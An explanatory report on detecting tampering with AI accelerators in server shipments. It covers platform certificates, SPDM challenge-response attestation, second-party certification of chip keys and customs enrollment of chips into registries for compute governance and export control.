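NCC Group's consultants examined what someone who intercepts a Dell server in transit could change without detection. They had Dell's documentation and source code, a workshop with its engineers, and network access to a lab server, so their opinion on physical tampering seems to rest mainly on reading the design. They do not claim to have covered the whole system.

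Their opinion was favourable. They found that each iDRAC holds its own key in protected hardware, that the keys would be hard to extract or clone, and that Dell's tool establishes the iDRAC's identity before relying on it for anything else. This last point matters because the inventory has no challenge and response of its own. Once the iDRAC has proved its identity with a fresh signature, the tool accepts what it reports about the other parts. But the iDRAC depends on what those parts report about themselves.

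If a thief opens the 37th server in transit and replaces accelerator 0640 with a counterfeit whose firmware reports the same model and serial number, the tool still prints "Match", because the iDRAC is genuine and the inventory matches the signed list. The tool would detect an ordinary replacement card that kept its own serial number. NCC Group expected counterfeits to become easier to detect as parts makers add ways for their products to prove their identity.

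NCC Group also recommended better protection against direct memory access, which lets a part such as an accelerator or network card read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. A malicious card might use this access to alter the checking software while it runs. A buyer could ask Dell whether it has followed this recommendation.

Dell seems to have added the TPM's identity to its signed inventory soon after the review. Diamond and colleagues report that Dell's tool also compares the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key certificate with the signed list, so replacing the TPM in transit would now cause a mismatch. They name no cryptographic identity for any other part in the list, so an accelerator, like a power supply, would still have lacked one.

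They also leave Dell's format unclear, because they describe all the project's platform certificates as attribute certificates even though Dell's contains a key. A buyer who plans to use software other than Dell's should first test it on a sample certificate.

### What US government buyers ask for

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) advises buyers to write the check into the purchase contract. The guide is for departments and agencies that operate National Security Systems, which are government systems for classified, military and intelligence work. The guide is advisory, although a Defense Department instruction requires the department's computers to have a TPM.

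The NSA recommends these terms:

- The manufacturer supplies a platform certificate with each machine.
- Every reseller that changes the hardware signs a delta platform certificate, which records the change.
- Each machine has to pass an acceptance test on arrival. It fails if the TPM is inactive, if the certificate is invalid or doesn't match the parts, or if Secure Boot, which blocks start-up software without an approved signature, is off.
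- The buyer may treat a machine that fails as defective and return it.

The NSA also warns that the TPM is typically optional on servers, and that some manufacturers make the platform certificate optional too. A buyer who forgets to order one of them may have nothing to check on delivery.

The aim is to test every machine, but the agency accepts that buyers may have to test a random sample until they have automated the process. A random sample would be a weak check on the example shipment. If someone has altered one of the 125 servers and the operator tests ten at random, the chance of picking the altered one is 8%. With five altered servers, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 35%. Sampling can therefore show that tampering is not widespread, but it can't account for all 1,000 accelerators.

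An agency that only wants machines in sound condition can reasonably return a server that fails the check. An official who is counting accelerators should be slower to do so, because the evidence would go back with the server, possibly to whoever made the exchange. The official would do better to record the reported serial numbers, photograph the labels and hold the server until the server maker and the importer have explained the mismatch.

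But a buyer that delays the check can lose its right to an exchange. For its PC service, Dell's *Guide to Secured Component Verification (On Cloud)* gives the customer 30 days from receipt to report a mismatch and get an exchange. If a reseller takes delivery, the 30 days apply to the reseller, and Dell accepts no responsibility for the parts once the machine leaves the reseller. Under similar terms for servers, an operator whose importer kept the servers in a warehouse for six weeks would have no claim against the server maker. The importer should therefore run the check as soon as it receives the servers.

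Government buyers also have little independent software for checking certificates. The NSA guide mentions that a program called HIRS can do the comparison. But the project's page, NSA's *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning*, describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, not production use. HIRS processes certificates in version 1.1 of the Trusted Computing Group's format, and the page lists support for version 2.0 as work in progress. A buyer whose server maker issues certificates in version 2.1 may have to use the maker's tool, in which case the maker would supply both the list and the software that checks it.

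### Three mismatches on the 37th server

The eight X1 accelerators on the signed list for the 37th server include numbers 0389, 0640 and 0877. In each of the following invented cases, one of these three has changed by the time the server reaches the operator. The TPM and the certificate are genuine in every case, so the challenge and the chain check succeed, and only the comparison of parts can show a problem. The result of that comparison depends on whether the server maker listed serial numbers.

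| What happened | Result if the list has serial numbers | Result if the list has only makers and models |
|---|---|---|
| A thief replaced 0640 with an older model, the X0 | Mismatch: X1 no. 0640 expected, X0 no. 2215 detected | Mismatch: eight X1 expected, seven X1 and one X0 detected |
| Someone replaced 0389 with 0951, a genuine X1 | Mismatch: 0389 expected, 0951 detected | Match |
| The importer's technicians replaced 0877, which was faulty, with 1204, a genuine X1, and kept no record | Mismatch: 0877 expected, 1204 detected | Match |

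The older model is the easiest to deal with. Staff should open the server and read the label on the accelerator. If the label also has X0 on it, the accelerator is almost certainly the wrong one, and staff then need to find out whether the exchange happened in the factory after signing or later. If the label has X1 and 0640 on it while the software reports an X0, someone may have moved the label to hide the exchange, or the software may have misread the part. Running a second inventory tool would help to show which. All of this assumes that the X0 reports its own model correctly. If the thief had altered it to report X1 and 0640, both columns would match, and the operator would need to challenge the accelerator's own key to detect the exchange.

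Such a challenge would not detect the genuine replacement unless the operator compared identities, because accelerator 0951 has a valid certificate from the chipmaker and performs like any other X1. In the delivery check, only the signed serial number reveals the swap.

The operator can learn more by searching the lists for the other 124 servers. If 0951 is on the list for the 52nd server, and 0389 turns up inside that server, somebody swapped the two accelerators within the shipment and all 1,000 are still there. It may have been a mix-up at the factory. If 0951 is on none of the lists, it came from outside the shipment and 0389 is missing. An official would then want to ask the chipmaker who first bought 0951, and would watch for 0389 elsewhere. The operator still has eight working accelerators in the server and might see no reason to complain, so an official can't rely on the operator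 to report the swap.

The undocumented repair gives the same kind of result as the unexplained exchange. One accelerator has gone and another of the same model has taken its place, and no setting in the software will separate an honest technician from a thief. Diamond and colleagues expected this problem. They note that replacing a broken part will cause validation errors later, and they tried several ways of bringing the record up to date:

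- With HIRS, someone signs a delta platform certificate that refers to the original, and the software follows the chain of changes. The owner of the machine generally signs it.
- With Intel's system, the buyer's administrator uploads the new configuration, and Intel issues new documents.
- With Dell's servers, the manufacturer's technicians collect a new inventory on site, and the Dell authority that signed the original signs the new one.

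These methods differ in who vouches for the new list. A Dell technician has been inside the server and has little reason to hide a missing accelerator. An administrator who uploads a configuration to Intel may have swapped the parts, and Intel would be signing what it received unless it inspects the machine. An owner who signs a delta certificate vouches for its own conduct, which is fine for a company tracking its own repairs but weak evidence for an official who suspects the company.

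In the example, the importer can still sign a delta certificate after the operator finds the mismatch. The certificate would record that 1204 replaced 0877, and the comparison would succeed from then on. But whoever took 0389 could get a similar certificate from a friendly importer. The operator should therefore also ask for evidence of what happened to the old part, such as a warranty record in which the chipmaker confirms that it received 0877 back. If the importer has no such record and can't produce the faulty accelerator, the operator knows only that 0877 is no longer in the server.

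A buyer should also settle in advance who will help with such a case. Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification*, which covers PCs, rules out technical support for components added or changed after the machine left Dell's factory. An importer that repairs servers under similar terms would have to issue the delta certificates itself, and the operator's verifier would need a rule for accepting them. Under a sensible rule, the verifier would accept the importer's signature for repairs made before delivery and require the chipmaker's confirmation whenever an accelerator's serial number changes.

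## How a second party can certify the accelerators themselves

Even a platform certificate that lists serial numbers wouldn't reveal a counterfeit that replaced accelerator 0640 and reported its model and serial number. Detecting the counterfeit requires a second signer to vouch for something in the accelerator that no one can read off a label.

### Why a key is better than a serial number

Counterfeit firmware can return any serial number, and a thief can easily copy a chip's certificate, but a counterfeit can't sign a fresh nonce without the chip's private key.

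The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre operators and their suppliers agree on hardware designs, calls the device identity key a "trustworthy serial number". Its *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) describes an attempt to cheat with a copied certificate. To save time, a verifier may compare only the hashes of certificate chains it has checked before. A fake device can pass this step by presenting a genuine device's chain and hash, but it then fails the challenge because it doesn't have the private key.

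A key identifies a chip reliably only if nobody else holds a copy. Some chips generate their own secret. For others, the factory generates it on separate equipment and injects it, which is faster on a production line, but someone at the factory could have kept a copy. The Open Compute Project recommends that devices generate their own secrets and requires manufacturers to report which method they use. An inspector should ask the chipmaker for that report before relying on the keys.

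The record should still contain the serial number, because staff who need to remove accelerator 0640 from a server can't read a key from the accelerator's casing.

### The SPDM exchange

The steps below follow version 1.4 of the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) from DMTF, an industry association for computer-management standards. The inspector's software is the "requester" and accelerator 0640 is the "responder".

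1. The two sides agree on a version of the protocol, on the functions that each supports and on the cryptographic algorithms.
2. The software asks for digests, and the accelerator returns a hash of each certificate chain that it stores.
3. If a hash is new to the software, it requests that chain, in several pieces if the chain is long. It checks the chain against a root certificate that the inspector already holds.
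4. The software sends a challenge, which contains a random nonce and the number of the chain that the accelerator should use.
5. The accelerator adds a random number of its own and signs a hash of the conversation so far.
6. The software checks the signature with the public key in the last certificate of the chain.

The accelerator signs the conversation, not only the nonce, so that nobody in between can alter the earlier messages, for example to make both sides use a weaker algorithm. The conversation includes a random number from the accelerator, which prevents the requester from choosing exactly what the accelerator signs. The software can then also ask for signed measurements of the firmware.

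The accelerator keeps its certificate chains in up to eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. In practice the manufacturer fills slot 0, although DMTF doesn't reserve it. DMTF makes slot 0 the default, requires it to hold a valid chain once the device has left the trusted environment where it got its first certificates, and advises writing to it only in such an environment, for instance a secure factory. DMTF expects that others, such as a platform integrator or an IT administrator, may fill the remaining slots. A server maker would count as an integrator. DMTF doesn't mention inspectors, but its rules for these slots don't exclude them.

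An inspector also has to choose the right key to record. DMTF allows the last certificate in the chain to belong to the device's permanent key. It also allows the permanent key to sign further "alias" certificates, which the device creates itself and whose keys can change with the firmware. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes this alias arrangement in a network processor. The factory writes one certificate into protected memory, and the chip creates two more each time it starts. The last of these belongs to the key that signs the chip's measurements. If an inspector recorded that key, the chip might no longer match its registry entry after a firmware update. DMTF recommends marking the certificate that carries the hardware identity, and the key in that certificate is the one to record.

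### Signing a statement about the existing key

The simplest method leaves the accelerator unchanged. The inspector's staff challenge accelerator 0640, check its answer against the chipmaker's certificate, and sign a statement that contains its serial number, a hash of its permanent public key, the server they found it in, the date and the method of checking. The inspector puts the statement in a registry. Later, a verifier challenges the accelerator, hashes the key in its certificate and looks up the hash in the registry.

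The statement could instead identify the accelerator's certificate by issuer name and serial number, as a platform certificate does with the TPM's certificate. This is weaker than using a hash if someone steals the chipmaker's signing key. The thief could issue another certificate with the same issuer name and serial number but a different public key, and the inspector's statement would then fit a counterfeit. The thief can't produce a different public key with the same hash.

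This method works without the chipmaker's permission, as long as the accelerator answers challenges. Several organisations can make statements about the same accelerator, and each can withdraw its own by changing its registry. However, the verifier needs access to the registry or a recent copy of it. A data-centre operator might also object to a registry run by a foreign customs office.

### Loading a second certificate chain

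The server maker or inspector can instead put its statement inside the accelerator. One SPDM command gets a certificate signing request from the device. The second signer's certificate authority signs the request, and another SPDM command writes the finished certificate chain into a slot. The accelerator can then present the chipmaker's chain from slot 0 and the second chain from, say, slot 2.

On many devices, two chains don't provide two independent tests. If a device doesn't support multiple keys, DMTF requires it to use a single key pair per algorithm for all its chains, so a successful challenge through slot 2 proves possession of the same key as a challenge through slot 0. The second chain contains the same kind of claim as a registry entry, and its main advantage is that the verifier can check it without contacting a registry.

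Controlling who can write certificates to the device is the difficult part. DMTF requires a secure session for writing to slots 1 to 7 outside a trusted environment. It recommends that the device also check whether the requester is authorised, but leaves the method to others. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* explains the risk for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their products. Without such checks, an attacker could install a false certificate, block someone else's slot, or wear out the chip's memory by writing to it repeatedly.

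By default, Caliptra assigns certificate slot 0 to the vendor, slot 2 to the owner and slot 3 to a tenant, such as a cloud customer, and leaves slot 1 free for future use. The factory can write slot 0 only once, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*. The vendor, owner and tenant each have a separate credential that controls who may write certificates. The scheme doesn't include an inspector, so an inspector would have to work through the owner, or the designers would have to assign it slot 1.

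An owner who can write a certificate slot may also be able to erase it. DMTF's erase command deletes the certificate chain and leaves the key. If the operator erased an inspector's chain, the accelerator would work as before, and the verifier would only see an empty slot, so it is better for the inspector to also keep a copy in a registry. Replacing the manufacturer's chain is worse. The Open Compute Project warns that if an owner does this for lack of space, nobody can securely reset the device in the field, and it has to go back to the manufacturer's provisioning facility.

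### Certifying a new key

The second signer can also have the accelerator supply a key that the chipmaker has never certified. IEEE 802.1AR, a standard for device identities, distinguishes between an initial identity (IDevID), which the device gets from its manufacturer, and a local identity (LDevID), which it gets later from somebody else. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) applies this distinction to the group's DICE scheme. The manufacturer must certify an initial key and bind it to the device during manufacture. A local issuer must certify a local key, which should become part of the device only after manufacture.

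A DICE device doesn't need to store each key. Its hardware combines a secret that is unique to the device (UDS) with a measurement of the first firmware, and it generates a key pair from the result. Each layer of firmware repeats the step for the next one:

CDI₁ = F(UDS, measurement of layer 1)

CDI₂ = F(CDI₁, measurement of layer 2)

F is a one-way function, and the keys are derived from secrets called compound device identifiers (CDIs). If someone changes layer 1, CDI₁ changes, and so does every key below it.

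The Open Compute Project has a draft specification on how outside parties should certify such keys. In Caliptra, the local identity key depends on the device secret and on "field entropy", random data that the owner can write into the chip's fuses when the chip arrives. A thief who extracted the device secret of accelerator 0640 in transit could recompute the factory key and answer challenges as 0640 indefinitely, but couldn't compute a local key that also depends on random data added after delivery. A local key would also protect against a chipmaker's employee who had kept copies of injected secrets. Whoever writes the random data must not keep a copy of it.

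The second signer must be sure that the new key is inside the accelerator. In the ordinary SPDM procedure, only the new key signs the certificate signing request. An operator who controls the computer between the inspector and the accelerator could therefore generate a key pair in software and submit a request for that key instead. The inspector would then certify a key that the operator could use on any machine.

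The Open Compute Project's draft closes this gap with a second signature. The device puts the request into a signed envelope with the inspector's nonce and a list of the inputs to the new key. CHIPS Alliance describes the procedure for Caliptra, which requires SPDM 1.3 or later:

1. The owner challenges the chip through the vendor's slot and checks the vendor's chain.
2. The owner asks for a signing request for the local key and sends a nonce.
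3. The chip returns the request in an envelope, which it signs with a key that chains back to the vendor's certificate.
4. The owner checks the envelope, and its certificate authority signs a certificate for the new key.
5. The owner loads the certificate into slot 2 and reads it back.
6. From then on, the owner can challenge the chip through slot 2.

The chipmaker's certificate therefore still matters in the third step. If a fake chip has a valid one, the envelope will look right too.

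New keys also make it harder to count accelerators. One accelerator can hold several keys, so an operator could register it twice under different keys. The registry should record the factory key beside every local key and reject a second entry for the same factory key.

An endorser can also tie its endorsement to the accelerator's firmware by certifying a key that depends on that firmware. According to the Open Compute Project's draft, such a certificate stops working when the firmware changes and works again if someone restores the old version. This would suit a test laboratory, whose findings apply only to the firmware it tested, but would inconvenience an inspector who wants to recognise the accelerator years later.

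### What survives a failure by the chipmaker

The table compares the methods for accelerator 0640. It assumes that the verifier requires the second endorsement and that the new key depends on fresh random data.

| What goes wrong | Registry statement on the existing key | Second chain for the existing key | Second chain for a new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the chipmaker's signing key after the inspection and certifies new fakes | Verifier rejects the fakes, whose keys are not in the registry | Verifier rejects the fakes, which have no second chain | Verifier rejects the fakes, which have no second chain |
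| The chipmaker had already certified a fake before the inspection | Inspector endorses the fake, unless another test exposes it | The same | The same |
| A thief copied the chip's factory secret before the inspection | The copy can answer for 0640 | The copy can answer for 0640 | The copy can't use the new key |
| A thief copies all the chip's secrets after the inspection | The copy can answer for 0640 | The copy can answer for 0640 | The copy can answer for 0640 |

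The Open Compute Project's draft describes the benefit in the first row as trust in the chipmaker at a point in time. The second signer relies on the chipmaker's certificates only on the day of the inspection. Suppose an inspector registers all 1,000 accelerators in March, and in June thieves steal the chipmaker's signing key and make 50 convincing fakes. In September, a verifier that accepts any chipmaker certificate could count 1,050 accelerators, while one that also checks the March registry would count 1,000.

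How much of this benefit remains depends on the verifier's policy. In a hypothetical case, each signer has a 1% chance of having its signing key stolen in a given year, and the two thefts are independent. If the verifier requires both signatures, there is a 0.01% chance that thieves could forge everything it asks for. If it accepts either signature, the chance is about 2%, compared with 1% for the chipmaker alone. Accepting a second signer as an alternative always makes forgery easier. An operator that trusts only its own certificates, as the draft envisages for large fleets, replaces the risk that the chipmaker's key is stolen with the risk that its own is.

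The problem in the second row is harder to deal with, since an inspector can't detect it with the cryptographic exchange alone. The draft suggests that an operator may use other signals when it issues a certificate. An inspector could compare the accelerator with the chipmaker's sales ledger, examine the board, or run a demanding computation on it. A cheap board with a stolen key would pass the cryptographic exchange but do badly on the computation.

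Every method available to the second signer relies on the chipmaker's silicon to keep the private key secret and on the chipmaker's firmware to sign only truthful reports. If the chipmaker had built in a way to extract keys, deliberately or by mistake, certificates from other organisations wouldn't fix it. A new key would help only if the flaw exposed the old secret but not the place where the chip stores the new one.

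### AMD's server processors

For years, AMD has sold processors with a place for a second signature. Its EPYC server processors have a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which can encrypt the memory of virtual machines so that a cloud provider can't read its customers' data. The customer needs proof that the virtual machine runs on such a processor.

In the original design, the processor generates a platform endorsement key. The chip's own key, which AMD has certified, signs it, and so does the owner's certificate authority. To add the second signature, the owner gets a signing request from the processor, signs it and loads the result back. A customer who checks both chains learns that the processor is genuine and that this particular provider claims it. If no outside owner has signed, the processor's firmware creates an owner key and signs with that, so the customer also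 has to check whose key made the owner signature.

AMD changed this in the later version, SEV-SNP, where the processor signs its reports with either a key specific to the chip or a key that AMD issues to a cloud provider, which the provider loads into its processors. AMD signs the certificates for both keys. The provider's certificate identifies the provider, but it gives no extra protection if AMD loses control of its signing keys, because AMD is the only signer. The provider's certificate also doesn't identify the chip, so an official who wanted to count processors would need the chip-specific key.

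The original design is the better model for a second endorsement. It shows that a chipmaker can keep its own certificate and still let an owner certify a key inside a mass-produced chip. But a signature on the two processors in the 37th server doesn't cover that server's eight accelerators.

### What accelerators allow today

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a network chip that holds NVIDIA's own certificate chain in slot 0 and lets customers add chains in other slots. NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, *ConnectX-8 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describe the same arrangement for three generations of network card. An integrator could therefore, in principle, certify the network adapters in an AI server.

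It's less clear how the integrator would certify the accelerators. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (December 2025) lists eight SPDM commands that its network chips support under version 1.1 of the standard. The list includes commands for reading certificates and issuing challenges, but not those for requesting a certificate signing request or writing a certificate chain. NVIDIA may provide a separate tool, or newer firmware may support the missing commands. A buyer should ask for the procedure and try it on one card before making plans that depend on it.

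NVIDIA's guide to attestation for its network products covers the cards, the BlueField-3 processor and the NVLink6 switch chip, but no accelerator. The public procedure for accelerators only reads data from the chip. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's question on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the procedure for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Software requests the signed report and the certificate through the driver, which uses SPDM to talk to the chip. The chip may therefore have certificate slots, but that doesn't show that an outsider can put certificates in them. NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the accelerators' security processors that would settle the question.

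The precedent from AMD's processors doesn't answer the question for AMD's accelerators either. Engineers from AMD and NVIDIA contributed to the Open Compute Project's draft, which suggests that the companies take the idea seriously, but not that their current accelerators implement it. Other open specifications are already stricter. OpenPRoT, which covers root-of-trust firmware, requires devices to support both the signing request and the command for writing certificates.

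A server maker or inspector should put these questions to the chipmaker in writing, for the exact model and firmware:

- Can anyone outside the company write to a certificate slot, and with which command?
- Who authorises the writing, and can the owner later erase the chain?
- Does the second chain certify the factory key, or can the chip generate another?
- If it can, does the chip sign the request with its factory-certified key?
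- Does the second chain survive a reset or a firmware update?

Until a chipmaker answers, the registry statement is the only method an outside party can rely on to certify accelerators, because it only requires reading.

### Linking the platform certificate to each accelerator

A server maker can use the same read-only access at the factory to add a reference to each accelerator's certificate to the component list.

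The format partly supports this. In the 2020 version, an entry can identify the component's own platform certificate, either by a hash of that certificate's signature or by its issuer's name and serial number. That certificate is a signed list of the component's parts, but a verifier needs the certificate for an accelerator's key to challenge it. Version 2.1 is more flexible, since an issuer can add a trait with a hash of the accelerator's public key. As in a registry statement, the hash is preferable because it still identifies the right accelerator if the chipmaker loses its signing key.

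On delivery, the operator's software would then check the 37th server as follows:

1. It checks the server maker's signature on the platform certificate and challenges the TPM, as before.
2. It reads the certificate of each accelerator and checks the chain to the chipmaker.
3. It compares the hash of each accelerator's permanent public key with the hash in the signed list.
4. It challenges each accelerator with a fresh nonce.

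The counterfeit that reported 0640's number would now fail. If it presented its own certificate, the hash wouldn't match the list, and if it presented a copy of 0640's certificate, it couldn't answer the challenge. Accelerator 0951, the genuine X1 that replaced 0389, would pass the challenge but fail the comparison.

The server maker must also challenge each accelerator at the factory before it signs the list. If it only copies certificates from a supplier's file, a counterfeit on the production line would end up in a server whose signed list contains the hash of a genuine accelerator's key. The buyer's check would fail on delivery, and nobody could tell whether the counterfeit was swapped in during transit or before the server maker signed.

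## How chips could be enrolled at import

A server maker can read the accelerators' keys at the factory and give its customer a signed list of them. The importing country has no such list, but it could make one at import, when customs already controls the goods. Officials would enrol each accelerator by checking it once and entering its key, owner and location in a registry.

### Who has proposed registries

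Most proposals would enrol chips at the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving every high-performance AI chip a cryptographic identifier at manufacture and recording its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose in a central registry. Customs agencies would inspect shipments, check them against the registry and seize undeclared chips. This comes closest to enrolment at the border, but customs officers would be checking existing records, not creating them.

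Other proposals come from work on international agreements, where each government wants to know that the others aren't hiding chips. Under the hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip to an international body. They would be allowed to keep data-centre chips only in a few kinds of place, such as data centres and storage sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) has a stricter design, which tracks every new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility and by default bars any transfer outside the regime. The paper traces the idea of chip tracking to Shavit (2023) and to Brass and Aarne (2024). The draft treaty in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, by default allows sales between member states. An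 import record would be more useful under that treaty, because chips would cross borders often.

The proposals differ on how soon a registry is possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes building tracking into the chips and treats methods that depend on hardware as a long-term goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers registries feasible in the near term and compares them to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. The disagreement is partly about the kind of registry, since one that only records identifiers needs no new hardware.

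In the United States, registry proposals mostly serve export controls. Before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a rule that would make chipmakers register AI chips at manufacture and make owners report transfers. It expected registration to be fairly simple, because two or three American vendors sell nearly all such chips. Transfer reporting would require foreign companies to report sales between themselves. The group knew of no US precedent for that and expected allies to object. Import enrolment avoids this problem because the importing country registers the chips under its own law.

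*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a registry at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or similar office. The registry would also help inspectors, who need to know which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, proposes that importers hire private inspection firms accredited by BIS.

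Congress is considering a different approach in the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a companion version. Companies would do the checks and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill.

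Malaysia imports AI chips and wants a registry. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators) they bring in, as *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. He didn't say whether they would have to disclose models and serial numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. A count alone would not reveal that someone had replaced a chip. In December he told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of importers, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

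No published design seems to have a customs office or inspectorate sign its own credential for each chip. The procedure below therefore combines existing parts: the server maker's signed list, the chips' ability to answer challenges, Avellar and Grunewald's inspection steps, and a registry. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

### The advance manifest

Before the 125 servers leave the factory, the importer sends customs a manifest of the 1,000 accelerators. It lists each accelerator's serial number, its model, a hash of its permanent public key and the server that contains the accelerator. The server maker can copy these details from its platform certificates and sign the list, and the importer adds the buyer and the destination.

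Avellar and Grunewald ask for a similar file before a data-centre inspection, with serial numbers, a rack map, shipping records and the names of the people who will accompany the inspectors. Their file doesn't include device keys. Serial numbers are easier to get, since any importer can copy them from the delivery papers, but they are weaker proof. If the server maker hasn't read the keys, customs could ask the chipmaker which key belongs to each serial number. If the chipmaker refuses, the inspectors will have nothing to compare the keys with when they first see them on the bench.

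The manifest should arrive before customs decides which servers to open. Otherwise the importer could correct the list for the chosen servers and leave the others wrong. Receiving it early also gives officials time to compare its total with the export licence, the invoice and the air waybill, and to search the registry for its keys. If accelerator 0640 already has an entry at a data centre in another city, they find out before the cargo lands.

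### Arrival and the place of inspection

When the servers arrive, staff count the crates, compare them with the waybill and look for damage. They can't challenge the accelerators until the servers are unpacked and powered, and the three obvious places to do that each have drawbacks.

| Place | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Port or airport | Nobody in the country has had the servers before the check | Space is short, power and cooling may be inadequate, and a backlog delays other cargo |
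| Bonded warehouse, where goods stay under customs control until release | One set of benches can serve many importers | Staff have to unpack and repack every server |
| Data centre | Power and cooling are in place, and the operator unpacks each server only once | The operator controls the building and network, and the servers have already travelled through the country |

Power is a serious constraint at import. Tom's Hardware lists the rated power of NVIDIA's H100 as 700 watts and its B200 as 1,000 watts, so at full load eight H100s need 5.6 kilowatts and eight B200s need 8, not counting the server's processors and fans. Answering a challenge takes far less than full load, but the server still has to start. Liquid-cooled servers may have to wait until they are connected to the data centre's cooling pipes.

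A bonded warehouse is probably the best choice for the example shipment if the country receives enough AI servers to keep the benches in regular use. A country with a few shipments a year could seal the crates at the port and send its inspectors to the data centre when the operator opens them.

### Unpacking and starting the servers

Customs can enrol accelerators before or after they go into servers. Before they go into servers, inspectors can plug each one into their own test machine, so the check doesn't involve the importer's equipment. But some accelerators fit only a special board that holds eight, and the inspectors would need a test machine for each type of accelerator. They would also have to record later which server each accelerator went into.

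Finished servers are easier to enroll because inspectors can query all eight accelerators in the machine where they will be used and record them together with the server's TPM. The inspectors must rely on a machine that the importer supplied, but they reduce this risk by starting it from their own drive, as buyers do when they check a platform certificate.

Starting the server is also a good way to detect outright fakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used replica servers that didn't work, labeled with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only compared stickers with a list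 could have approved every replica, but trying to start the replicas would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives against the names they received in advance.

### Challenging the chips and checking the chain

The inspectors disconnect every cable except the power cables and their own network cable, and look for wireless adapters, before their equipment challenges the TPM and each accelerator. Otherwise, a genuine chip in another building could respond in place of a fake one in the server.

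For inspections of data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result with cryptographic challenges, since challenges take more time and resources. But at import, most of the work goes into unpacking and starting the server. Once it runs, challenging all eight accelerators takes little longer than challenging one. The inspectors could also run a demanding computation on all eight at once to check for cheap boards with stolen keys. This would take perhaps ten more minutes per server and require full power and cooling.

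To check the certificate chains, the inspectorate can use its own software or send the evidence to the chipmaker's checking service. The service is simpler and detects recently withdrawn certificates, but the chipmaker learns which accelerators are in which customs warehouse, and checks stop if the connection fails. An inspectorate that wants an independent record should check locally and download the list of withdrawn certificates each morning.

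The software also compares each key with the manifest. An accelerator passes if its chain is valid and its key is listed. If the chain is valid but the key isn't listed, like that of 0951 in the 37th server, the accelerator is genuine but unexpected, and the inspectors hold the server while they trace the chip. If the accelerator gives no valid response, they try again with another cable or another server, because faulty genuine chips fail in the same way as fakes. After the last server, they look for keys on the manifest that no accelerator has matched. These keys belong to missing accelerators, which the inspectors can only identify with certainty if they have checked every server.

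### Signature, registry entry and release

The inspectorate now signs a registry statement about each accelerator's existing key. The statement should cover only what the inspectors saw, and it should attribute the owner's name to the importer, who supplied it.

The signing key should be kept in a hardware security module at an office, because inspectors carry the bench computer around and connect it to other people's machines. The bench can send its results to the office, where a second official reviews them and the module signs. Customs could do all this itself or accredit private firms to do it. Grunewald and Aarne name the Big Four accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV as possible export auditors. Such firms could supply staff quickly, although the importer would be paying them.

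The registry stores the signed statement with the owner's name and the address. Each entry should also show whether an inspector challenged the accelerator or only copied its details from the manifest. If the chips are sold later, the new owner should confirm the transfer. Otherwise a company could clear its own record by claiming to have sold chips to someone who never received them.

Governments have to decide who may read the registry. Johari referred to a public registry, in which journalists and rival companies could spot contradictions, but which would also reveal how much computing power each company has. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, and he recommended a secure and confidential reporting mechanism. One compromise would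 let anyone who has an accelerator look up its key without seeing the rest of the list.

Finally, staff close the server, attach a numbered seal and add the number to the entry, and customs releases the server. If one accelerator fails inspection, customs can hold only that accelerator's server or the whole shipment. Holding the whole shipment makes sense if the inspectors checked only a sample, because a failure then casts doubt on the servers they didn't open.

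### Every server or a sample

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 accelerators are not as declared, and the inspectors challenge *n* accelerators chosen at random. Each bad accelerator has a chance of 1 − *n*/1,000 of escaping the sample. The inspectors miss all ten only if every one escapes, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *n*/1,000)¹⁰

If inspectors sample 50 accelerators, their chance of catching at least one bad one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They need to sample about 260 for a 95% chance. The formula understates the chance because inspectors never pick the same accelerator twice, but the difference is negligible here. It also assumes that the check always recognises a bad accelerator.

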